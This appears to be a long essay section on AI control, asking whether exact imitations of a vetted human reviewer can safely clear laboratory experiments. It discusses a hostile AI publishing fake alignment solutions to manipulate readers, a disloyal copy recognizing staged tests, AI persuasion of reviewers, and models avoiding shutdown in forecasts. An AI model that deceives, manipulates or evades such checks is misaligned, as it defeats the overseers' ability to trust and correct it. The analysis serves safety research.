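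The more impressive the requested work, the worse this problem gets. Suppose a model thinks there is a 1% chance that, by some future date, a hostile AI will be publishing under the researcher's name. If the laboratory asks for an ordinary paper, which both would be equally likely to write, the chance that the model predicts the AI's writing is 1%. Now suppose it asks for a complete solution to the alignment problem. The researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one by then, while the AI would publish something that looks like one half the time, to manipulate its readers. The chance that the model predicts the AI's writing is now

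(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001)

or about 83%. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about chess. An exceptionally strong game from 1990 was probably the work of human masters, but one from 2022 almost certainly involved a computer.

A model that imitates a malign superintelligence can be dangerous without being superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that person's advice either. They also note that the method is safe only if the future was already likely to be safe, because a model that predicts no hostile AI has none to imitate.

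Asking about the near future may not help. If the date is next week, the chance that a hostile AI is writing might fall a hundredfold, but so might the chance that the researcher solves the problem by then, in which case the answer would still be about 83%. Models may also not believe a future date. Hubinger and colleagues found that an early OpenAI model often judged news articles dated after 2022 to be fake, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Labeling all training text with its true date and source might help. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking for the work of humans in a world without advanced AI, so that the model doesn't predict other AI systems.

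A more modest proposal is to ask only for the person's next day of work. The model would then predict another day that starts on the same date, with the person reading the notes from all the previous days. The person could easily produce each day's work, so a hostile AI remains an unlikely author. But this brings back the problem with resets, because the person's colleagues never vetted somebody who forgets each day's work and wakes up to a growing pile of their own notes.

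### A copy that asks when it is unsure

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2022, which hands doubtful decisions to the person, doesn't have to guess correctly in new situations. In full, it works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of possible descriptions of the person. Each is a complete policy and has a weight, which is the probability that it is the true one.
2. Whenever the person makes a decision, it multiplies each description's weight by the probability that the description gave to that decision, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
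3. It ranks the descriptions by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that description and all those above it.
4. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept descriptions gives to that action.
5. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask the person to choose.

Suppose α is 0.05 and the imitator has three descriptions of the reviewer. A report arrives without its log file:

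| | Weight | Request the file | Reject the report | Clear the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Description 2 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Description 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| What the imitator does by itself | | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0 |

The imitator ignores Description 3, which has only 1% of the total weight. Its probabilities of clearing and rejecting the report add up to 0.88, so it passes the report to the reviewer the other 12% of the time. If the next report concerns a kind of experiment nobody has run before, Description 1 might give a 0.95 probability of rejecting it, and Description 2 a 0.95 probability of clearing it. The lower probability for each action is then 0.05. These add up to 0.10, so the imitator asks the reviewer the other 90% of the time.

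For any single decision, this gives strong protection. If Description 1 is true, the reviewer clears 2% of reports like the one in the table. The imitator never clears one itself and passes 12% of them to her, so together they clear 0.12 × 0.02 = 0.24%. They request the file 90.8% of the time, compared with 90% if she worked alone. In general, the two together can at most double the probability of any action at a given step, and they never take an action she would never take.

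Such small increases can multiply over a long task, so Cohen and colleagues prove a separate theorem about whole sequences of events. They show that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the person making every decision, it is also unlikely with the imitator. Earlier guarantees assumed that the world restarts, as if a self-driving system got a new car after every crash. This theorem covers a world that never restarts, and it applies however bad the event is.

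The theorem has demanding assumptions. The true description has to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic for a human being. Both the environment and the person must meet the fairness condition. The imitator must also never drop the true description. The chance that it ever does is at most α divided by the description's starting weight, so α has to be far smaller than that weight, which nobody knows. A smaller α is safer but makes the imitator ask the person more often. When it asks, the answer is only as good as the person's judgment in that situation.

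Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on the travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to fussy clients. The imitator had 3¹² (531,441) possible descriptions of her, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. After 1,000 steps, its estimates were still cautious. For one combination of restaurant features, its most probable description gave a probability of 0.222, but the descriptions it kept ranged from 0.111 to 0.444, so it used the lowest, 0.111. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked her about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation at only three-eighths of the steps, so it asked her about roughly 4% of the recommendations.

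The imitator did far better in this trial than the theorems guarantee. If all the descriptions start with equal weight, the theorem on questions limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step. With these settings, the theorem on unlikely events guarantees nothing unless the person's own probability of causing the event is below 1 in a number with more than 10¹⁹ digits. That theorem proves that this kind of protection is possible in a world that never restarts, but the laboratory couldn't use it to show that a particular disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The trial was also easy in one important respect, because the true description was on the list.

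### Simpler systems that ask for help

The full method takes too much computation to test with language models, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, but robotics researchers use simpler systems that also ask for help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a version of the DAgger method called ThriftyDAgger. In this version, the robot decides to call on the expert when several trained copies of its model produce different actions, which suggests that the situation is new, or when it estimates that it is likely to fail.

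Checking whether a few copies disagree is a poor substitute for checking whether all plausible descriptions of a person disagree. Copies trained on the same record can agree because they share a mistake, and in Johnson and colleagues' image-labeling experiment, disagreement among models greatly understated their error. Cohen and colleagues think using a set of models may be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the set covers all the important possibilities.

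*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) measures novelty more directly, as a situation's distance from those already covered. Its system, CRSAIL, finishes each attempt and then queries the expert about all the unfamiliar situations together. This saves a good deal of time because the expert doesn't have to stand by to take over. But the answers come too late to change that attempt, and the laboratory needs its copy to get an answer before clearing a dangerous experiment.

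## What a perfect copy inherits from the person

Even if the laboratory had an exact copy of its reviewer, the argument would depend on premise 4, that she is reliable in the situations where her colleagues vetted her. They have good reason to trust her in her present job, but they know much less about how she would handle a decision she has rarely or never faced.

### What vetting establishes

Employers vet people by checking records, talking to former colleagues and watching how a candidate works. They learn how the person behaved in past roles, where the person had limited power and someone could usually have discovered misconduct.

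A long, clean record may contain little evidence about how someone responds to temptation. The reviewer makes about 25,000 decisions in ten years. Suppose only 20 of them gave her a chance to gain something by letting harm through, and she behaved well every time. Someone who gave in to 14% of such temptations would still have a 5% chance of behaving well all 20 times (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Her own rate is probably far lower, but the record alone doesn't show it.

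The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a harsher description. It compares a human to a badly designed AI that is full of security holes and safe only in the sense of "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

### Experts who disagree with themselves

An exact copy reproduces the person's inconsistency along with their skill. Ulery and colleagues retested 72 fingerprint examiners, each on 25 pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012). The examiners repeated 89% of their match decisions and 90% of their non-match decisions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". Examiners who had wrongly ruled out a match repeated the mistake only 30% of the time.

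Experts also disagree with each other. In 2014, the organizers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees independently judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26%). If both had accepted papers at random at the conference's usual rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. A laboratory that copies one expert therefore copies judgments that an equally qualified expert would reject.

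### How easily people can be talked into a mistake

An exact copy is as easy to persuade as the reviewer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured how well people resist persuasion when they have money at stake. They paid 888 people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. The quiz takers gave the following shares of correct answers:

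| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people did only slightly better than chance.

Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point per question, mainly because people increasingly resisted its wrong arguments. A copy of a person that is reset after each conversation couldn't learn to resist them.

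Later experiments used newer models and much better human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

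The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. Accuracy mattered little, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

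Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. However, if a reviewer approves a dangerous experiment and changes her mind a week later, it may be too late to stop it.

Other research has found smaller differences between AI and human persuaders. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that language models can match humans, but that success depends strongly on how people use them. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were members of the public discussing politics, whereas a safety reviewer knows her subject, can take her time and can ask a colleague.

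Studies of doctors suggest that experts are less easily misled by wrong advice, but are still misled. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside an AI's suggested rating, with no argument for it. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

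Advice can also help experts on balance while making them easier to mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. Changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no citation and only 35% of the time when it had one. Someone who wanted the reviewer to clear a dangerous report could presumably add citations too.

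### People who passed vetting and betrayed their employers

Security agencies examine their staff more closely than most laboratories do, and still miss traitors. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, and passed two polygraph tests during that time. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied on and off from 1979 to 2001. Both had worked for their agencies for years before they began spying.

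Such cases are rare. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, a 2017 report for the US Defense Department, Katherine Herbig counted 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. In the mid-2010s, about four million people held US security clearances. If that number had been constant and every spy had held a clearance, fewer than one clearance holder in a million would have become a spy each year, or about one in 44,000 over a 30-year career.

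Neither assumption is quite true, and the count leaves out anyone who was never caught. If the authorities catch only one spy in ten, the career figure rises to about one in 4,400. That figure is also a rate per person, not per decision, and one spy may betray an employer hundreds of times.

The figures also describe people who feared prison and whose jobs limited what they could access. A laboratory can't infer from them how often the same people would have betrayed it if they had been offered far more, or had known that nobody could punish them.

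### When human judgment leaves familiar ground

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai argues that human values probably fail in the same ways as machine learning systems do, in unfamiliar situations and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a system. A person's values developed in a limited range of situations, and Dai sees no reason to expect them to work outside that range.

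He thinks that even an AI trying to help could cause such failures. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or put them in situations where their values give "essentially random answers". It might offer pleasures more addictive than any video game. While trying to find out what people most want, it could in effect search for inputs that their values handle badly. If they asked it for moral arguments, it might produce some that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

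Dai also worries about deliberate manipulation, because he thinks attack is easier than defense. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the desired values, so an AI can learn to manipulate by trial and error. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. Cutting off all outside contact would prevent manipulation, but it would also keep people from learning anything that might improve their values.

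It's easy to find a question on which a decent person's instincts offer little guidance. If a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed to have feelings, would it be wrong to switch the game off? Would it help to save the game first, if nobody ever intended to restart it? What if an identical game were running on another computer? A reviewer with an impeccable record might have no reliable answer to any of these questions.

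Critics of the comparison point out that people can notice when they are confused, stop and reason explicitly. Human reasoning has worked well on subjects our ancestors never faced, such as physics. An image classifier, by contrast, can fail on a picture almost identical to one it gets right. People's instincts and theories can also check each other. For example, a feeling that killing is wrong may stop someone whose theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die.

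These checks sometimes fail because people are good at finding arguments for what they already want, so their reasoning and instincts can err in the same direction. Cults and murderous political movements have overcome both in large numbers of people, using only human persuaders. The comparison with machine learning doesn't show how often a careful person would fail in a new situation, but it gives the laboratory a reason not to assume that ten good years of ordinary reviews show how the person would do in one.

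Being a copy would also be a new situation. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen accepted that if unusual observations would make real people begin to suspect they were running on a computer, an accurate imitation would suspect it too. The reviewer has never had evidence that she is a program, that her childhood memories belong to somebody else, or that no court could send her to prison. An exact copy that found such evidence would react as she would, but her colleagues have never seen how she would react.

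### Is this a risk people already accept?

Supporters of imitation can reply that all of this is also true of the person. A laboratory that employs the reviewer has already accepted that she may be inconsistent, gullible or secretly disloyal, and an exact copy adds no new flaws. If the laboratory rejected the copy for these reasons, it would have to reject her too.

Cohen came close to this reply when commenters on his proposal raised similar worries. One thought that people are fairly harmless only while they have little power over others, and expected a group of imitations to become a clique hostile to real humans. Dai asked whether the imitations might panic or develop ambitions to rule the world. Cohen suggested asking what the real people would do if someone called them in to make the same decision. If those people were well adjusted, he doubted that everyone would end up dead, however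 strange things got. He considered the remaining worries minor compared with the usual dangers of advanced AI.

He also thought operators could keep imitations under control. They could watch everything the imitations did, decide what information reached them, and reward or punish them using almost no resources. He called this "a dictator's dream". He thought the danger of extinction would then resemble the problem of keeping power over many people, which rulers have solved before. Dai answered that no known solution is very robust, and that the operators' unusual power might corrupt their own values.

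The reply that people already accept the risk is sound if the copy takes over the reviewer's job and nothing else changes, but it is weaker if the copy gets a job she never had. A hospital that trusts a surgeon to operate accepts the risk of a bad operation, and perhaps of a bad surgeon, but not the risk of putting that surgeon in charge of every hospital in the country. Likewise, the laboratory trusts a reviewer whose colleagues can question her decisions and whom it can dismiss. If the copy decides alone, on matters no reviewer has ever decided, the laboratory takes a risk that it did not take when it hired her.

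People may also accept a risk only because they have no better option. Even if the copy is no worse than the person, a laboratory might be able to use it more safely.

### Whether the person's trustworthiness is a ceiling

A single answer from a perfect copy is no more trustworthy than the answer the person would give in the same circumstances. But the laboratory chooses those circumstances and decides what to do with the answer. By doing either well, it can get a lower rate of harm from the copy than it would by giving the person the job.

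#### Trying the copy on staged cases

The laboratory could show the copy thousands of sabotaged reports before giving it any real work, resetting it each time so that it never learned it was being tested. Suppose, as before, that her colleagues are 99% sure the reviewer is loyal, and that a disloyal reviewer would clear one sabotaged report in ten. If the copy rejects 100 in a row, the probability that she is disloyal falls to

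(0.01 × 0.9¹⁰⁰) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰⁰)

or about one in 3.7 million. The laboratory would have learned more about her loyalty than years of watching her could show. If the copy failed, the laboratory could decline to use it, and would also have a good reason to investigate her.

This assumes that the copy matches the reviewer herself, not her colleagues' guess about her, and that the staged reports are convincing. A traitor who recognized every staged report would reject them all, and the probability of disloyalty would stay at 1%. If a traitor recognized a random nine in ten, the test could still work with enough reports. A clean run of 100 would lower the probability only to 0.37%, but a clean run of 1,000 would lower it to about one in 2.3 million. More tests would not help against a traitor waiting for one particular opportunity that the laboratory never thought to stage.

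#### Choosing what the copy sees

The laboratory could also use the copy only in conditions in which the reviewer works well. In an earlier example, she asked for a missing log file 90% of the time overall, but 99% of the time on calm days. A copy with exactly her policy would ask 99% of the time if it started every report as she would on a calm morning.

The laboratory could also restart the copy from the time when her colleagues vetted her. Ames and Hanssen both turned traitor after they were hired, and a restarted copy would not go through whatever might change her later, such as debts or a grudge. But it would also lack what she learns on the job, and restarting does nothing about a weakness she already had when they vetted her.

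A filter could pass unfamiliar reports to a group of people and send the copy only the ordinary ones. It could also remove or shorten messages that try to influence the decision. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that limiting an AI's messages to human length and speed would help, but even the limited AI was as persuasive as a coached debater. The laboratory might also remove something useful. In the study of physicians, those who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it carried a citation and 34% when it didn't. Removing citations to protect the copy from bad advice could therefore make it ignore good advice too.

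Whoever runs the filter has to recognize unfamiliar or manipulative reports, which is the same kind of judgment the copy has to make. A report whose novelty is hidden well enough would get past the filter and reach the copy.

A more ambitious idea is to give the final say to idealized people, such as simulated humans who live among friends in a safe, familiar environment that outsiders can't reach. They would face fewer temptations and less manipulation. But they might understand a crisis less well than the people living through it, and someone would still have to choose what they learn about the outside world.

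#### Checking its answers

The laboratory could have the copy read each report twice and let an experiment go ahead only if the copy cleared its report both times. The fingerprint examiners repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions, so a second reading would catch about 70% of errors like those.

Further readings may add little, because they quickly remove chance mistakes but leave blind spots. Suppose one dangerous report in 200 contains a kind of danger that the reviewer never notices, and she misses one in 200 of the others because her attention slips. A single reading misses about 1% of all dangerous reports. Two readings miss about 0.5%, and so do ten. The laboratory also loses more good experiments with each extra reading. If she wrongly rejects 5% of safe reports through similar slips, two readings would reject nearly 10% of them and ten would reject 40%.

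A copy of a different expert could find some of the dangers the reviewer misses. This helps more when the two experts tend to miss different things. Two people with the same training may overlook the same flaw, and a persuasive enough report could convince both.

The second reader should also not see the first reader's decision. Seeing one wrong rating cut the success rate of very experienced radiologists almost in half, and a colleague's "clear" might mislead a reviewer in the same way. Hiding the first decision is easy when the second reader is a copy the laboratory has reset.

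## The same judgments at machine speed and scale

Suppose the laboratory has an exact copy of its reviewer, and she is reliable. The proof still depends on premise 3, that the environment is fair, meaning that the world responds to the outputs and not to who produced them. That premise is less likely to hold for a copy that reviews 10,000 reports a day. The copy works faster than anyone can react, people behave differently toward it, and the safeguards that limit one employee's mistakes may not work on it. It also makes far more decisions than she does, which matters even if the premise holds.

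### A thousand times as many decisions

The reviewer wrongly clears a dangerous report once in 1,000 reviews. For simplicity, suppose she knowingly clears a sabotaged one exactly once in a million. The copy's probabilities are the same:

| | The reviewer | The copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per working day | 10 | 10,000 |
| Honest mistakes | One in 100 days | 10 a day |
| Betrayals | One in about 400 years | One in 100 days |
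| Chance of at least one betrayal in a year of 250 working days | 0.25% | 92% |

A thousand human reviewers exactly like her would also make 10 mistakes a day, so none of this makes the environment unfair. But the laboratory has employed only one of her, and it may have judged her error rate acceptable because it meant just one mistake every few months.

The betrayal figures assume that each review carries its own small risk. If the one-in-a-million figure instead reflects doubt about whether she is a traitor at all, more reviews don't make her more likely to be one, but they give a traitor 1,000 times as many chances to do harm. The copy's mistakes would also be correlated. A report that exploits one of her blind spots could get past every instance of the copy, whereas a thousand different people would have different blind spots.

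### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Suppose a laboratory tests its copy on 1,000 reports and then runs it for 100 days, during which it handles a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a way to estimate from the smaller number how a model will behave on the larger one. For each test question, they estimate the probability p that the model would misbehave, rather than just recording whether it did. They do this either by reading the model's own probabilities or by asking the same question many times. Then they look at how fast the highest values of p rise as the test gets bigger.

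The method turns each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare such a score is. Extending the line gives a forecast for questions too rare to have turned up in the test.

For example, suppose the laboratory tests its copy on 1,000 sabotaged reports and finds the first two figures below (all four are invented). Here −ln p is 16 in the first row and 8 in the second, so it halves when the reports become ten times rarer. Continuing this pattern gives the last two rows.

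| How rare the report is among sabotaged reports | Chance that the copy clears it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 55 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 7 |

The laboratory would almost certainly have seen no failures if it had shown the copy each test report once. According to the forecast, though, among 100,000 sabotaged reports there is probably one that the copy would clear about one time in seven.

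Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tried for worst cases, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error over those combinations was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

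They also forecast misaligned choices, such as avoiding a shutdown, under 100,000 sets of developer instructions. When no instructions in the test had made a misaligned choice more likely than not, the forecasts for the worst instructions were off by 14 percentage points on average. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when doing real work.

The researchers never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many questions as they tested. That range would be just enough for the laboratory to test 1,000 reports and forecast for the million that its copy reviews in 100 days. They also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, so the forecasts don't allow for new kinds of questions or for attackers who adapt to the model. The ten worst reports in a small test may not reveal a rare trick that works for an unrelated reason. Jones and colleagues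 suggest updating the forecast while a model is in use, which would help with gradual changes.

### Harm that builds up before anyone notices

The proof counts steps rather than hours. Suppose the laboratory changes its report form on a Monday, and the new layout makes the reviewer misread a column, so she wrongly clears one report in 50. By the time somebody notices on Wednesday evening, she has reviewed 30 reports and has probably cleared at most one dangerous report. An exact copy misreads the column just as she does, but by then it has reviewed 30,000 reports and wrongly cleared about 600.

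If a colleague questions one of the reviewer's decisions the next day, she will have made about 10 more, while the copy will have made 10,000 more. So the same decision gets a different response from the world before the next one, and fairness rules out that difference. The laboratory could count a decision's timing as part of the output, but then a copy that answers in seconds would no longer be an exact match.

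On August 1, 2012, automated software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks, made unwanted trades for 45 minutes. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the SEC, the US markets regulator, traces the loss to old code called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when they added up to the right amount. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the part that kept count and didn't test whether the old code still worked.

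In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth, and no second person checked. The new software used a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so when the new orders arrived, the eighth server started running that old code. The code didn't detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. A person making the same mistake by hand, at one trade every 10 seconds, would have made 270 in that time.

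Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and people generally didn't read them. Senior staff then saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop the trading. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because those servers began running the old code too.

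The SEC wrote that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight's software didn't imitate anybody's judgment, and an exact copy of a sensible trader might have stopped after the first few hundred pointless trades, provided it could see them all. So the case is weak evidence about copies, but it does show that the people overseeing a fast system can be slow to stop it. Knight's staff needed 45 minutes, even though they knew the business and had every reason to act.

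### How people treat a judge that never goes home

Because the reviewer can take only 10 reports a day, teams have a reason to check their own work before using one of her slots. They have less reason if the copy answers in seconds. Suppose one report in 50 is dangerous when she reviews them, and she catches 95% of those. That gives her usual one mistake in 1,000 reviews. If teams get careless and one report in 25 is dangerous, a copy that also catches 95% makes one mistake in 500, which doubles the harm per review even though its judgment is the same as hers.

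Attackers have more to gain from fooling a widely used judge. Suppose it costs $1 million to develop a disguise that gets a dangerous report past the reviewer, each success is worth $50,000 to the attacker, and the laboratory would notice after five. The attacker would take in $250,000 and lose $750,000. If 50 laboratories use copies of her, and each takes five cases to notice, the same disguise brings in $12.5 million. Her record as a single employee doesn't show how well she would resist such an attack, because nobody would have had enough reason to try one. Laboratories could remove much of the incentive by warning each other promptly.

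One more good reviewer is unlikely to change what a laboratory's competitors do, but if an imitation of that reviewer approved thousands of experiments a day, those competitors might cut their own reviews to keep up. AI companies worry about what rivals learn from them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

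With enough copies at work, much of what each one reads would come from other copies. Some people expect this to go badly, because language models that talk to each other for a long time often drift into strange subjects. Others see no reason why good behavior should usually fail to carry over from one instance to billions. An exact copy would respond to these conversations as the reviewer would, but no one has seen how she responds to thousands of copies of herself.

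### What keeps one person's mistakes small

Fatigue makes the reviewer less careful, but it also makes her stop after 10 reports. An exact copy that starts from her tired state makes the same decisions she would make when tired, but it can keep reviewing all night.

Suppose the reviewer's colleagues can reread five reports a day and always spot a mistake in a report they reread. They reread half of her 10 daily reports and so catch half of her mistakes, which means a dangerous experiment gets through once in 200 days. The copy writes 10,000 reports a day, so they catch only one in 2,000 of its mistakes, and nearly 10 dangerous experiments get through each day. That is about 2,000 times as many as with the reviewer, although the copy makes only 1,000 times as many decisions.

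People also learn from their mistakes. If the laboratory takes 30 working days to discover that a cleared experiment was dangerous, the reviewer has done another 300 reviews by then, with a 26% chance of at least one more mistake. In the same time, the copy has done 300,000 reviews and made about 300 more mistakes. Once somebody tells an exact copy about the mistake, it becomes as careful as she would, but only if the laboratory keeps that information in the copy's history.

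The threat of a lawsuit or dismissal may also make her careful, but it may not have the same effect on a copy that knows it is a copy. Dismissal also removes someone who turns out to be unreliable, and this is easier with a copy because the laboratory can switch off every instance at once, without notice or a hearing. But it would then need 1,000 people to do the copy's reviews. If it has let its own reviewers go, managers who suspect a problem will be tempted to leave the copy running while they investigate.

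### How much AI work people still check

AI companies already hand much of their work to AI, though mostly with people still involved. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall. Engineers still had to approve the code. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but that humans remained involved and there was no significant end-to-end acceleration.

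A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded less cautious. In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing abilities. He may have meant that AI helps with particular parts of the work, which wouldn't contradict the report.

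METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Even 2.9 is far below the copy's factor of 1,000. A research program moves only as fast as its slowest necessary step, so it can speed up far less than the tasks it gives to AI.

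Checking is often such a step. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but software output rose by less. With AI agents, code review became the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Such a firm has an obvious reason to let AI do the reviewing too, and reviewing is the job the laboratory has in mind for its copy.

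### Comparing the harm with the benefit

Supporters can reply that a count of the copy's mistakes is meaningless without a count of the good it does. A hospital with 1,000 surgeons has more deaths in surgery than a hospital with one, but it also saves more patients, so the deaths alone are not a reason to employ fewer surgeons.

The reply is strongest when the copy reviews work that would have gone ahead anyway. If one report in 50 is dangerous, 10,000 reports include 200 dangerous ones. Without review, all 200 of those experiments would go ahead. Only 10 do when the copy reviews them, so the laboratory is better off with the copy, even at 10 mistakes a day.

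If the laboratory runs 10,000 experiments a day only because it has the copy, those 10 mistakes are new harm, and the benefits of the experiments have to outweigh it. They may well do so if the harms are small and the laboratory can repair them. But the laboratory would have chosen its 10 most promising experiments first, so the benefit of each additional experiment probably falls as the number rises, while the danger may not fall.

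A harm that nobody can recover from is different because it also ends the benefits. If the copy averages one betrayal per million reviews, it has a 92% chance of at least one within a year. If a single betrayal could cause such a harm, large daily benefits wouldn't make up for it.

Even here, the risk may come from the number of reviews rather than their speed. Suppose a safety project needs a million reviews. The chance of at least one betrayal is 63%, whether the reviewer takes 400 years or the copy takes 100 days. Finishing early might even be safer if the project protects people from some other danger. The equal risk holds if the laboratory stops at a million reviews and the world has time to react to problems along the way. If the laboratory uses the speed to take on more and more projects, the risk keeps growing.

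### Using the speed for checking

The laboratory could also have the copy do fewer reviews and make each one more thorough. The reviewer checks about ten reports in an eight-hour day, spending about 48 minutes on each. If the copy did 100 reviews a day instead of 10,000, it could put 100 times as much work into each as she does. It could open every log file, redo the calculations and look up similar accidents. If this removed 90% of its mistakes, it would make one mistake every 100 days, as she does, while reviewing ten times as many reports.

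Extra work of this kind helps when mistakes come from haste or from missing information that the copy can look up. Like repeated readings, it does little to correct her blind spots. Some checks, such as a two-week toxicity test, can't be sped up. If the extra checking produces questions for human staff, those staff become the bottleneck, as the code reviewers did at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. A laboratory racing against competitors may also find it hard to limit itself to 100 reviews a day when it could do 10,000.

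Some safeguards would barely slow the copy. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check of the new software could have prevented Knight's loss. It also faulted Knight for having no automatic limits to stop orders once the firm's total exposure got too large. A laboratory could similarly suspend the copy whenever its clearance rate moved outside the usual range.

It could also wait three days before starting any experiment the copy had cleared, which would give people back some of the time to react that the copy's speed takes away. If they reread 100 random clearances a day, and a confusing new form had made one in 50 a mistake, they would have a 99.8% chance of rereading at least one of those mistakes before the first experiment began. But if one clearance in a million was a betrayal, the same 300 rereadings would have only a 0.03% chance of including one.
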